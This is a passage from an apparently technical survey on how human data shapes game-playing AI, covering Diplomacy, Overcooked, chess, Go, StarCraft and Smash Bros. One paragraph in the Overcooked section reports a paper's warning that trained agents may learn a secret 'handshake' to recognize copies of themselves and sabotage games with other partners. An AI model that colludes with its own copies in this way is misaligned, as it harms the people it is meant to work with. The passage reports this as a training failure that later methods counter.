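The seven-player results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent in a game with six copies of another, so an even share of the score was 14.3%. The comparison included DipNet and SearchBot, an earlier agent that searches for an equilibrium one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. It also included HumanDNVI-NPU, which learns by self-play much as DORA does but starts from networks trained on human games. Throughout training, HumanDNVI-NPU takes its candidate actions from the original imitation policy.

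| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA was formidable when most of the other players were copies of itself, and a lone SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six of them. But a lone DORA scored less than an even share (one seventh) against six SearchBots. It scored more than an even share against six DipNets, though a plain imitation policy with the same type of network did about as well (23.4%) without any search. DORA later averaged 13% in a tournament with people.

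Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA in the same way from a different random start, and the matches between the two runs are the clearest evidence of incompatibility. One run scored 7.5% when it played against six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed. If one run had simply been weaker, the stronger one should have scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players.

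DORA also plays differently from people. Jacob and colleagues measured its top-1 accuracy on individual orders in human games at 29.1%, compared with 37.8% for HumanDNVI-NPU. For rough comparison, DipNet reached 47.5% on a different set of human games, and an untrained network restricted to legal orders reached 6.4%. DORA trained without any human games, so it must have found a good part of human play just by learning what works.

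### Other explanations for DORA's results

More training may not have helped DORA. It could have been undertrained, since seven-player games take much more compute to simulate, and Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller network for them than for the two-player version. But they report scores at several stages only for the agents that started from human networks, and more training hurt those agents. Among six SearchBots, HumanDNVI-NPU scored 36.3% after 50,000 updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. Its score among six DipNets fell too. This decline is what we would expect from an agent drifting away from its partners' conventions, since one that was merely undertrained should improve.

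Weak exploration has more support as a partial explanation. A version of DORA trained from scratch without the double-oracle step scored 3.5% among six SearchBots after 300,000 updates. Another 60,000 updates with that step raised its score to 8.0%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training alone, but a better search for actions might well have raised DORA's score of 11.0% too. Weak exploration would not explain why each of two similarly trained DORAs did badly among copies of the other.

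The agent from each training run may also have learned to evaluate accurately only the positions that its own style of play produces. Its value network would then make errors with unfamiliar partners, even if their conventions were easy to adapt to. The 2021 experiments cannot distinguish this problem from truly incompatible equilibria, and both may have contributed. The distinction matters because more varied training could fix unreliable evaluations without human data.

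### Playing well with people without human data

Researchers call the ability to work with unfamiliar partners *zero-shot coordination*. They have studied it mostly in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points together for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that Overcooked agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves but far worse when paired with a model trained to imitate people.

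One response is to keep agents from relying on arbitrary choices. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) trains an agent as if its partner might have swapped any labels that the rules of the game treat alike. In the driving example, left and right are such labels, so always driving on one side now earns −2 on average. If drivers could also stop for a guaranteed payoff of 0, the agent would learn to stop, which is safe with any partner but worse than driving on the same side as everyone else.

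The method produced agents that could play Hanabi with people, but it needs to know the game's symmetries in advance. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that incompatible policies can also tie for best under the method's objective. A tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but they point out that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

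Another response is to train with many partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play, which trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies from different stages of their training. It then trains a new agent to work well with all of them. With human partners in Overcooked, this agent scored higher than both ordinary self-play agents and an agent trained with an imitation model of people. Human data is therefore not always necessary, and training with a varied set of artificial partners can work better than training with a poor human model.

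This approach avoids the fourth premise, because an agent that can recognize and adapt to many conventions doesn't have to settle on the human one in advance. But training must produce partners that behave enough like people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example where it doesn't. In one kitchen, onion soup is the efficient choice, so every partner in the population makes it. When a person prefers to make tomato soup, the trained agent spoils the soup.

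Some methods create varied partners by training each new one to score badly with the existing ones. But *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) warns that agents may learn a "handshake", a signal that lets them recognize their own copies and sabotage games with anyone else. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) counters this with CoMeDi, an algorithm that starts some training games from positions that a mixture of partners has reached, so an agent can't tell from the position which partner it has. In the user study, people followed several conventions, and CoMeDi was the only method whose average score with people was higher than an expert human partner's.

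In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) went back to self-play with a single partner but varied the kitchen. Their agent had never seen the two test kitchens, yet it scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in them. In a fixed kitchen, an agent can succeed by memorizing movements, such as walking to the third square from the left. Those movements stop working when the layout changes, which may be why varying the layout also helps with new partners. The result supports the idea that some self-play failures come from narrow experience.

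The study's 80 human participants rated the new agent the most enjoyable to work with, but E3T scored highest. E3T trains in the test kitchen by self-play, with randomness added to its partner's moves. Neither agent uses human data.

Varying the environment does not remove conventions altogether. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that self-play agents trained across many kitchens still chose different actions in the same situation. The team therefore trained a new agent with a population of such partners, again across many kitchens, and had it predict what would happen next. With 73 human partners in two kitchens, it scored significantly higher than agents trained with five earlier methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and the method from Jha and colleagues. None of the six agents learned from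 human games, so the study does not show whether human data would have helped further.

These results are evidence that self-play does not have to fail with people in every cooperative game. They come from Overcooked, where a player chooses from six actions at each step and can see at once what the partner is doing. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions and must commit to one before seeing anyone else's. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues noted that no method without human data had been shown to compete with people in a large cooperative environment. Success in Overcooked does not change that, because Overcooked is a small environment.

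## Predicting human moves with search in chess and Go

Players in chess and Go have no allies, so an agent can't fail by following the wrong convention. This makes the games a simpler test of human-regularized planning. Researchers can test whether adding search to an imitation policy makes it better at predicting human moves or only makes it stronger. The result depends on how strong the players are, how researchers tune the search and how good the original imitation policy was.

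### How the search picks moves to examine

AlphaZero and similar programs contain no explicit KL penalty. They use Monte Carlo tree search with a *policy prior*, the probability that a network gives each move before any search. The search consists of many simulations called *playouts*. In each playout, the program does the following:

1. It starts from the current position and picks a move by the rule below. It then picks a reply for the other player by the same rule, and so on.
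2. When it reaches a position that no earlier playout has reached, it stops and applies the value function.
3. It adds the result to the running average of every move along the path.

The rule is to pick the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c_puct · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the playouts that went through a, and τ(a) is the prior probability of a. The program has visited the position N times and has tried a in n(a) of those visits. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior probability but few visits, and the constant c_puct sets its size. After the last playout, the program plays the most visited move or samples a move with probability proportional to its visit count.

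In a program built only to win, the prior saves time by steering the search toward promising moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo used a prior trained on human games for this purpose. A human prior also keeps the final choice closer to human play, because a move that people rarely make gets few visits unless its results are good. The visits follow the prior when c_puct is very large, and nearly all go to the move with the best average result when it is very small.

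### The penalty inside the search

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that this rule amounts to a KL penalty. The share of visits that each move receives approximates the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

The exact solution is π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we count one extra visit for every legal move, the selection rule always picks a move whose share of visits is no higher than π(a), so the shares keep moving toward the solution.

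How close the moves' shares get to the solution depends on the length of the search. If the solution stayed fixed, no move's share could differ from it by more than (m − 1)/(m + N), where m is the number of legal moves and N is the number of visits. With 30 legal moves and 49 visits, that limit is 0.37, so the match may be rough in a short search. The solution also shifts during the search as the averages change.

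Jacob and colleagues give the weight of the penalty as

λ = c_puct · √N / (k + N)

Grill and colleagues set k to the number of legal moves, which simplifies their proofs. Jacob and colleagues set it to zero, because a Go position can have 362 legal moves and their searches made only 49 visits below the starting position. With k = 0, λ simplifies to c_puct/√N.

The formulas above correct two misprints in the paper by Jacob and colleagues. The paper puts a plus sign in front of the penalty, which would reward the agent for deviating from the prior. Its main text also makes λ proportional to c_puct · √N, so the penalty would grow with more search.

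The penalty fades as the search continues. At c_puct = 2, λ is about 0.29 after 49 visits and 0.03 after 5,000. In piKL, λ stays the same however long the search runs. For λ to be 0.29 after 5,000 visits, c_puct would have to be about 20.

The three-move example shows the effect. The chess and Go programs in these experiments score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Ignoring draws, the winning chances of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70 for moves A, B and C become 0, 0.10 and 0.40. If the search has already found these values, the solution is as follows (rounded):

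| c_puct | Visits | λ | Chance of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the prior) | – | – | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| 10 | 49 | 1.43 | 57%, 30%, 13% |
| 2 | 49 | 0.29 | 36%, 23%, 40% |
| 0.5 | 49 | 0.07 | 10%, 7%, 83% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.03 | 4%, 3%, 93% |

The same formula applies at every position in the tree, and positions further ahead get fewer visits, so λ is higher there. At c_puct = 2, λ is 1.0 in a position with only four visits. The search therefore favors fairly ordinary human moves in later positions, while its choice in the current position depends more on how good each move is. This somewhat resembles Diplodocus, which uses a higher λ for predicting than for acting, although here the difference is a side effect of the visit counts.

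Tree search also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from piKL. Its penalty is infinite if the agent gives zero probability to a move that has positive probability under the prior, so tree search reduces the probability of inferior human moves more slowly than piKL does. In the last row of the table, move A keeps a probability of 4%, while piKL's formula with the same λ would give it about four in a million. Jacob and colleagues found that having a reasonable penalty mattered more than its exact form.

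### Better prediction and stronger play

For their chess experiments, Jacob and colleagues used three of the Maia networks, trained on games by players rated in the 1100s, 1500s and 1900s respectively. These networks predict both a person's next move and who will win, so they can supply both the prior and the value function. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016.

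Each search used 50 playouts, a tiny number for a game engine. The chess test left out the first five moves by each player, which people often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Top-1 accuracy, in percent, was:

| Network and players | No search | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100, chess players rated 1100–1199 | 51.1 | 51.2 | **51.3** | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
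| Maia1500, chess players rated 1500–1599 | 52.4 | 52.7 | **52.9** | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia1900, chess players rated 1900–1999 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | **54.3** | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | **58.5** | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 points, so most of these differences are real, but the improvements are small. The effect on strength was much larger. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games at each setting between the network with search and the same network without it. Counting a draw as half a win, the version with search scored:

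| Game | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Maia1900) | 72% | 80% | 88% | 92% | 94% |
| Go | 73% | 81% | 88% | 95% | 96% |

A score of 88% corresponds to a lead of about 350 Elo points. As c_puct falls from 10 to 2, Maia1900 gets stronger and predicts human moves more accurately. Below 2, it gets slightly stronger but its predictions become less accurate. At 0.5, they are less accurate than they are without search.

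Both versions sampled moves from their policies, so search might have won mainly by avoiding occasional random blunders. Jacob and colleagues checked this by repeating the matches with sampling that strongly favored each policy's most likely moves. At c_puct = 2, search still scored 86% in chess and 85% in Go. At c_puct = 10, its score in chess dropped from 72% to 62%, so some of the advantage at that setting came from avoiding random errors.

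Search improved the predicted probabilities as well as the top choice. Raw visit counts are unsuitable for calculating cross-entropy, because a human move with no visits would have zero probability and make the cross-entropy infinite. Jacob and colleagues instead used the exact solution of the penalized problem. At the best settings, cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia1900 in chess and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go.

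The accuracy gains were larger for stronger players, rising from 0.2 points for Maia1100 to 0.5 for Maia1500 and 1.1 for Maia1900. They were also larger in slower games. For players rated in the 1900s, search added 0.8 points when each player had three minutes for the whole game and 1.7 points when they had ten. With fifteen minutes and an extra fifteen seconds per move, it added 2.2 points, though this figure comes from fewer games and is less certain.

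We would expect this pattern if the search were modeling human calculation, since strong players with time to think calculate more. But they also make better moves, so anything that shifted the network toward better moves might produce the same pattern. Either way, these players make good moves that the network misses in a single pass.

No people played against these agents. Jacob and colleagues infer that a well-tuned search would bring Maia1900 closer to the level of the players it imitates. The inference is reasonable, but a 350-point lead over the network without search cannot be converted directly into a rating against humans.

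### Studies where search hurt prediction

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had concluded the opposite when they developed Maia, and they left search out because it made the networks worse at predicting human moves. Each of the nine networks was trained on 12 million games and was most accurate on players near its own rating band, with the highest accuracy at 52.9%. Adding a search of 10 playouts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more playouts did not change this.

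Jacob and colleagues attribute a similar result in a later study by the Maia team to search settings borrowed from a standard engine. Their table partly supports this explanation, because Maia1100 lost 3.7 points with the smallest c_puct. But the loss was larger in the original Maia experiment, so other details of the search may have contributed. One possibility is how the program values moves it hasn't tried yet. Some programs treat them as losses, while Jacob and colleagues used the average value of the moves already tried.

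A more recent failure of search is harder to explain by a weak penalty. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2, a later version of Maia that covers all skill levels with one network, to imitate 16 champions of the 20th century. Adding a search of 100 playouts at c_puct = 1.5 cut its accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%. At those settings λ is about 0.15, roughly the same as in the c_puct = 1 column above, where search helped Maia1900.

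Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that the search explored too broadly. Maia-2's value estimates may also be unreliable for games between champions. The search did bring the model closer to the champions on a separate measure of style, though the team warns that this measure may reward smoothing. A human prior does not guarantee that search will improve prediction.

Engines without a human prior predict human moves much less accurately than imitation networks do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of human chess moves, and that Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. In Go, Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of the engine KataGo, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level. These versions matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of professional moves, while the human-trained network with search matched 58.5%. Most of the accuracy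 therefore comes from the human data, and search adds about one percentage point.

### Better networks

Since those experiments, better imitation networks have improved accuracy by more than search did. The following models all predicted moves in the same 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes:

| Model | Parameters | Search | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
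| Maia (network for the nearest rating band) | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

Allie, the model from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, learned from 91 million blitz games. It treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human did, and in 0.1% of those where the human played on.

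Allie's search runs more playouts in positions where the model predicts a person would think longer, averaging 50. Because λ falls as visits accumulate, the extra playouts also weaken the pull toward the prior. Quadrupling the predicted thinking time halves λ. Search raised Allie's overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the gain was clearer for players rated 2300 and above.

Maia-3 predicted human moves better than Allie, without any search and with less than a quarter of the parameters. Monroe and colleagues credit its design, which represents each of the 64 squares separately and adapts to how pieces move. The result is compatible with calculation mattering in human play, because a network can learn to do some planning in a single pass, which leaves less for an explicit search to add. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier research that found signs of such planning in one of Leela's networks.

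Other work has made it easier to choose which people a model imitates. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) steers one of Leela's networks with written prompts that describe an opening or skill level. It leaves the original network unchanged and trains a smaller one to adjust its output. The result is competitive with specialized models at predicting human moves.

The Go program KataGo gained a human-imitation network in July 2024. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can set the network to imitate an amateur of a given rank, or professionals of any year back to 1800. It runs alongside KataGo's usual network, so the program can combine human-like move choices with a strong search. KataGo's developers describe one such setting as very strong, "possibly mildly-superhuman", with some human style remaining. That description does not measure how well the setting predicts human moves.

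### MATILDA: learning how much search should count

The value function in the experiments by Jacob and colleagues came from human games. MATILDA, the system that Carlson built from Maia-3 and Stockfish, takes its evaluations from a superhuman engine instead. It works in four steps:

1. A version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters lists the 16 moves that a person is most likely to play. Even for players rated above 3000, the list includes the actual move 99.7% of the time.
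2. Stockfish evaluates each of the 16 moves.
3. A small network compares the moves, using Maia-3's predictions, Stockfish's evaluations and the time limit of the game. It produces a correction δ(a) for each move.
4. The final probability of each move is proportional to τ(a) · exp(δ(a)), where τ is Maia-3's policy.

This is the same formula as piKL's best policy, with δ(a) in place of Q(a)/λ. In piKL, a given advantage in reward always multiplies a move's odds by the same factor. MATILDA instead learns from human games how much an advantage should count, which can vary by position. It is trained only to predict human moves, so it learns to favor the engine's preferred moves only as much as people do.

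MATILDA's gain in accuracy, from 60.1% to 66.1%, was for players rated above 3000. The improvement in negative log-likelihood shrank quickly at lower ratings:

| Rating | Reduction in negative log-likelihood, blitz |
|---|---|
| 2700–2799 | 0.4% |
| 2800–2899 | 4.2% |
| 2900–2999 | 11.6% |
| 3000 and above | 18.5% |

The tiny gain below 2800 is weak evidence about whether search would help there. Stockfish had not evaluated most of those blitz positions, so MATILDA was mostly working without engine scores.

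To separate the effect of search from that of the extra training among players rated above 2800, Carlson trained two models with MATILDA's design on the same smaller dataset and gave only one of them Stockfish's evaluations. The evaluations improved negative log-likelihood by 2.3% for players in the 2800s, 5.1% in the 2900s and 9.6% above 3000. The model without them was only about 0.5% better than Maia-3. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave similar results, except above 3000, where the gain was 6.6%.

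The gain may not entirely reflect human calculation. Maia-3's adjustment for rating becomes unreliable above about 2600, so the engine may partly be compensating for the model's underestimation of elite players. The top group also has only 105 players, after Carlson removed accounts identified as engines or flagged for breaking the site's rules. Still, predictions improved for 91% of them.

Repeating the experiment in Go helps with the first concern, because KataGo's human network is designed to imitate professionals. Search evaluations improved predictions of professional moves by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. Professionals in 2014 and 2015 could not have learned their moves from modern Go engines, so calculation explains the improvement better than memorized engine play does.

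In Go, search had almost no effect on how accurately strong amateurs' moves were predicted. Jacob and colleagues did find a gain for chess players rated between 1900 and 1999, but they started from a much weaker imitation network. Taken together, the two studies probably mean that search helps where people calculate beyond what the imitation network already captures. As networks improve, search would then help mainly in predicting the strongest players.

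### What prediction tests miss

Models that predict people almost equally well can play at very different levels. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* shows this most clearly, because its team also put Allie online for 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. The last two columns give the rating that each version's results corresponded to:

| Version of Allie | Top-1 accuracy | Level against players rated 1100 | Level against players rated 2500 |
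|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 1134 | 2136 |
| 50 playouts for every move | 55.9% | 1180 | 2318 |
| More playouts where people think longer | 55.9% | 1196 | 2528 |

The two versions with search have the same accuracy but are 210 points apart against the strongest opponents. The version without search is 0.2 points less accurate but plays almost 400 points below the best one.

One reason is that accuracy counts every move equally, while a single bad move can decide a game. In a game of 40 moves, one blunder changes accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. If a model avoids that blunder but mispredicts the human's move elsewhere, where the error is harmless, its accuracy stays the same.

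Another reason is that prediction tests use only positions that people reached. After each prediction, the test continues with the move the person played, even if the model chose a different one. In a real game, the model has to continue from the positions its own mistakes lead to, and covariate shift can compound those mistakes. Its opponents can also adapt to its play, for example by attacking repeatedly once they notice that it defends badly. The players in recorded games couldn't do this because they weren't playing against the model.

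Accuracy is also a poor guide to how a program seems to the people who play it. Many of Allie's opponents liked its style, but they often complained about blunders late in the game. Yet Allie's accuracy in prediction tests rises toward the end. The complaints may reflect a real weakness that average accuracy does not show, or the players may have judged Allie more harshly because they knew it was a program. A study where players did not know whether they faced a person could help distinguish these explanations.

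## Human data in AlphaGo and AlphaStar

DeepMind used human games to build AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's training also included a KL penalty for departing from human play. But DeepMind wanted these programs to win, not to play like people, so its tests of their components are evidence about how human data helps an agent become strong.

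### The human policy in AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe its four learned parts:

1. An imitation policy learned from about 28 million positions in games between strong players on the KGS Go server. It predicted 57.0% of moves in held-out games, while the best earlier result from another group was 44.4%.
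2. A second policy started as a copy of the imitation policy and then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself. Nothing penalized it for leaving human play.
3. A value network learned to predict who would win when the second policy played against itself.
4. A much faster imitation policy, with an accuracy of only 24.2%, played simulated games to the end as another way to evaluate positions.

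AlphaGo combined these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search, with the imitation policy as the prior. AlphaGo played better with this prior than with the reinforcement-learning policy, even though the reinforcement-learning policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy when neither used search.

Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. This makes sense given how the search works. If all moves look equally good so far, the search first tries a move with prior probability p after roughly 1/p visits to the position. If a human prior gives the best move 10%, the search tries it after about 10 visits. A more confident policy that gives it 1% delays this to about 100 visits, and many positions deep in the search never get that many. Overconfidence does little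 harm when the policy's top-ranked move is usually right, but it makes the search worse at finding a better move when that one is wrong.

Human data was less useful for judging who was winning. A value network trained on complete human games memorized their results because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues instead generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.234. AlphaGo also played better with a value function based on the reinforcement-learning policy than with one based on the imitation policy.

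AlphaGo could play moves that humans rarely would, even though its search used a human prior. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. If the prior gave the move that probability, a search of 50 playouts, as in the chess and Go experiments by Jacob and colleagues, would almost certainly never have tried it, but a search of 100,000 playouts probably would have. With 100,000 playouts and c_puct = 2, the move would need an advantage of only about 0.6 percentage points in winning probability to receive half of the visits.

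Humans also play moves that have a low probability under a human model. Google gave the same 1-in-10,000 estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one Lee won.

### AlphaGo Zero: stronger without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presents DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without the human data used by earlier versions. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

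AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so that score does not measure the effect of dropping human data alone. In separate tests, a more modern architecture improved the program by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more.

AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. Master used the same architecture and learning algorithm, but its training started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Master also kept the hand-designed inputs and fast simulated games of earlier versions, so the match did not isolate the effect of human data. It shows that human data was unnecessary for superhuman Go, but not that starting from human games made Master weaker.

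Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to imitate human players, then tested how well each network predicted professional moves:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network, 3 days | 49.0% |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% |

AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player within a day, although it was worse at predicting human moves. The difference in accuracy is small, partly because many good moves in Go are good for both people and programs. The human-trained network had also learned from KGS games rather than professional ones, so its results probably understate how well imitation could do. The stronger of the two AlphaGo Zero runs was also better at predicting human moves, so self-play does not necessarily move steadily away from human play as the player improves.

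AlphaGo Zero predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the human-trained network, with a mean squared error of about 0.18 compared with 0.21. (The paper's main text reverses this comparison, but its results table is clear.) Self-play also produced the more accurate position evaluator in the original AlphaGo.

Given how AlphaGo Zero works, the earlier result about priors may mean that a search prior needs to be varied, as human play is, but doesn't need to come from humans. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to match the share of visits each move receives in its own searches, which preserves some probability for alternatives. During self-play, the program also adds random noise to the prior at the start of each search so that it may try any move.

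### Three uses of human data in AlphaStar

StarCraft II is much harder to explore than Go. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, seeing only part of what the opponent does. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before the game is won or lost. It also plays without search, so its network has to learn good strategies in training.

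In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so ordinary reinforcement learning discourages it from using them. The agent is very unlikely to discover by chance the long sequence of actions needed to use air units effectively.

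Human data addresses this problem in three ways:

1. **Initialization.** AlphaStar starts as an imitation policy trained on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. This policy alone ranked above 84% of human players.
2. **A KL penalty.** Throughout reinforcement learning, the agent pays a penalty when its action probabilities differ from those of the imitation policy.
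3. **Statistics of human games.** In some training games, the agent receives a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the first 20 buildings and units that the player made. It earns extra reward for following that strategy, even if it doesn't yet play it well enough to win.

The penalty slows drift in the policy that can eliminate a strategy from training long before the agent has learned whether the strategy is good. Suppose an opening requires 20 particular choices in a row. A policy that makes each choice with probability 0.9 completes the opening in about 12% of games. If that probability drifts down to 0.5, the agent completes the opening about once in a million games and has almost no chance to improve at it.

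To measure what each use contributed, Vinyals and colleagues added them one at a time in a simplified version of the experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races. The resulting Elo ratings were:

| Training | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | – |
| Imitation only | 936 | 787 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 | 84 |
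| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 |
| The same, plus statistics of human games | 1,540 | 140 |

On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent has 418. AlphaStar therefore barely learned to play without human data. Starting from the imitation policy fixed that. Reinforcement learning then improved on that policy by only 84 points without the penalty that kept the agent near human play, but by 464 points with it.

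Vinyals and colleagues added the components in a single order, so these ratings don't show what the statistics would contribute without the penalty. They also stopped each run after 10 billion steps, and a longer run without human data might have done better. The test opponents came from AlphaStar's own training program, which relied on human data throughout, and some followed strategies that the researchers had picked by hand. These opponents may have favored agents that had practiced against humanlike strategies, though that can hardly explain a rating of 149.

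The full AlphaStar system also used human data in its opponents. It trained in a league that included *exploiters*, agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Each time the exploiters that targeted the main agents added a copy of themselves to the league, they restarted from the imitation policy and trained to find a new weakness. After 44 days of training, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

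### Why AlphaStar need not play like a person

Vinyals and colleagues state that they used human data to help exploration and preserve strategic diversity. They also wanted AlphaStar to be robust against the strategies people are likely to use. An agent can meet all these goals without playing like a person. To beat an early attack, for example, it needs to have faced that attack in training but doesn't need to use it.

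The penalty was also only one term in the training objective, alongside the reward for winning. Over 44 days of training, the agent could move far from the imitation policy wherever doing so won enough games. When it played people online, it used only the trained network, without a strategy summary or an anchor policy.

In DeepMind's 2019 blog post *AlphaStar*, professional player Diego Schwimer says the program has "strategies and a style that are entirely its own" and attributes its unusual play to training in the league. Dario Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project, found that it felt like playing "a 'real' game of StarCraft", but he was talking mostly about fairness. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act and how much of the map it could see at once, and those limits would make any agent's play feel more human.

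AlphaStar probably kept some human habits. It could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but it did not seem to exploit this ability. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to its human prior. Neither this observation nor the players' impressions measure how closely the final agent matched human play. Ratings don't measure this either, since an agent can earn the same rating with ordinary or very strange strategies.

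### Four roles for human data

These systems used human data in different roles, which matter at different times:

| Role | What the human policy does | Does it still act during play? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Supplies the network's initial weights | No | AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning policy |
| Guide to exploration | Keeps human strategies in the training games | No | AlphaStar's penalty and strategy summaries |
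| Search prior | Directs the search toward likely human moves | Yes, but less as the search gets longer | AlphaGo's search |
| Lasting constraint | Penalizes the agent's choice for departing from human play | Yes, for as long as the search runs | piKL |

AlphaStar and piKL both penalize KL divergence from an imitation policy, but AlphaStar applies the penalty only during training, while piKL applies it to each decision. The 380-point gain therefore shows that a penalty can help an agent learn, but not that a penalty during play would make an agent stronger, keep it humanlike or help it work with human partners, which became a goal of anchoring in Diplomacy.

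A human starting point, in turn, guarantees little about where training ends, as the decline of HumanDNVI-NPU during self-play showed in Diplomacy.

Imitating a broad range of human play may not even be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an example from Video Pre-Training, a 2022 project that trained agents to play the video game Minecraft by imitating a large collection of human gameplay. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the broad imitation model, it failed to learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe. A model further trained on only the first few minutes of human games avoided this problem. The researchers hypothesized that people consistently gather resources and make simple tools in those minutes, so the model learned the basics better.

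*Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026), an agent for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, combines several of these uses of human data but is explicitly not designed to be humanlike. Its developers first trained it on about 840,000 human games, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward the imitation policy. They lowered the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.003. They also gave the agent no humanlike reaction delay because they wanted the strongest possible player.

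The smaller of the two Faynt models won 240 of 244 games against 14 other released agents. Those agents reacted 21 or 24 frames late (about 0.35 or 0.40 seconds), which must have helped Faynt, but it also won all 68 games against an agent with no delay.

Even before reinforcement learning, a model could play better than another that was more accurate at predicting human players in general. Janati and colleagues gave the smaller model extra training that emphasized wins by highly ranked players and also taught it to match the larger model's predictions. It then won 69.7% of its games in a benchmark against other agents. The larger model, without extra training, predicted human players in general more accurately but won 45.4% of its games.

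## Agents against agents in no-press Diplomacy

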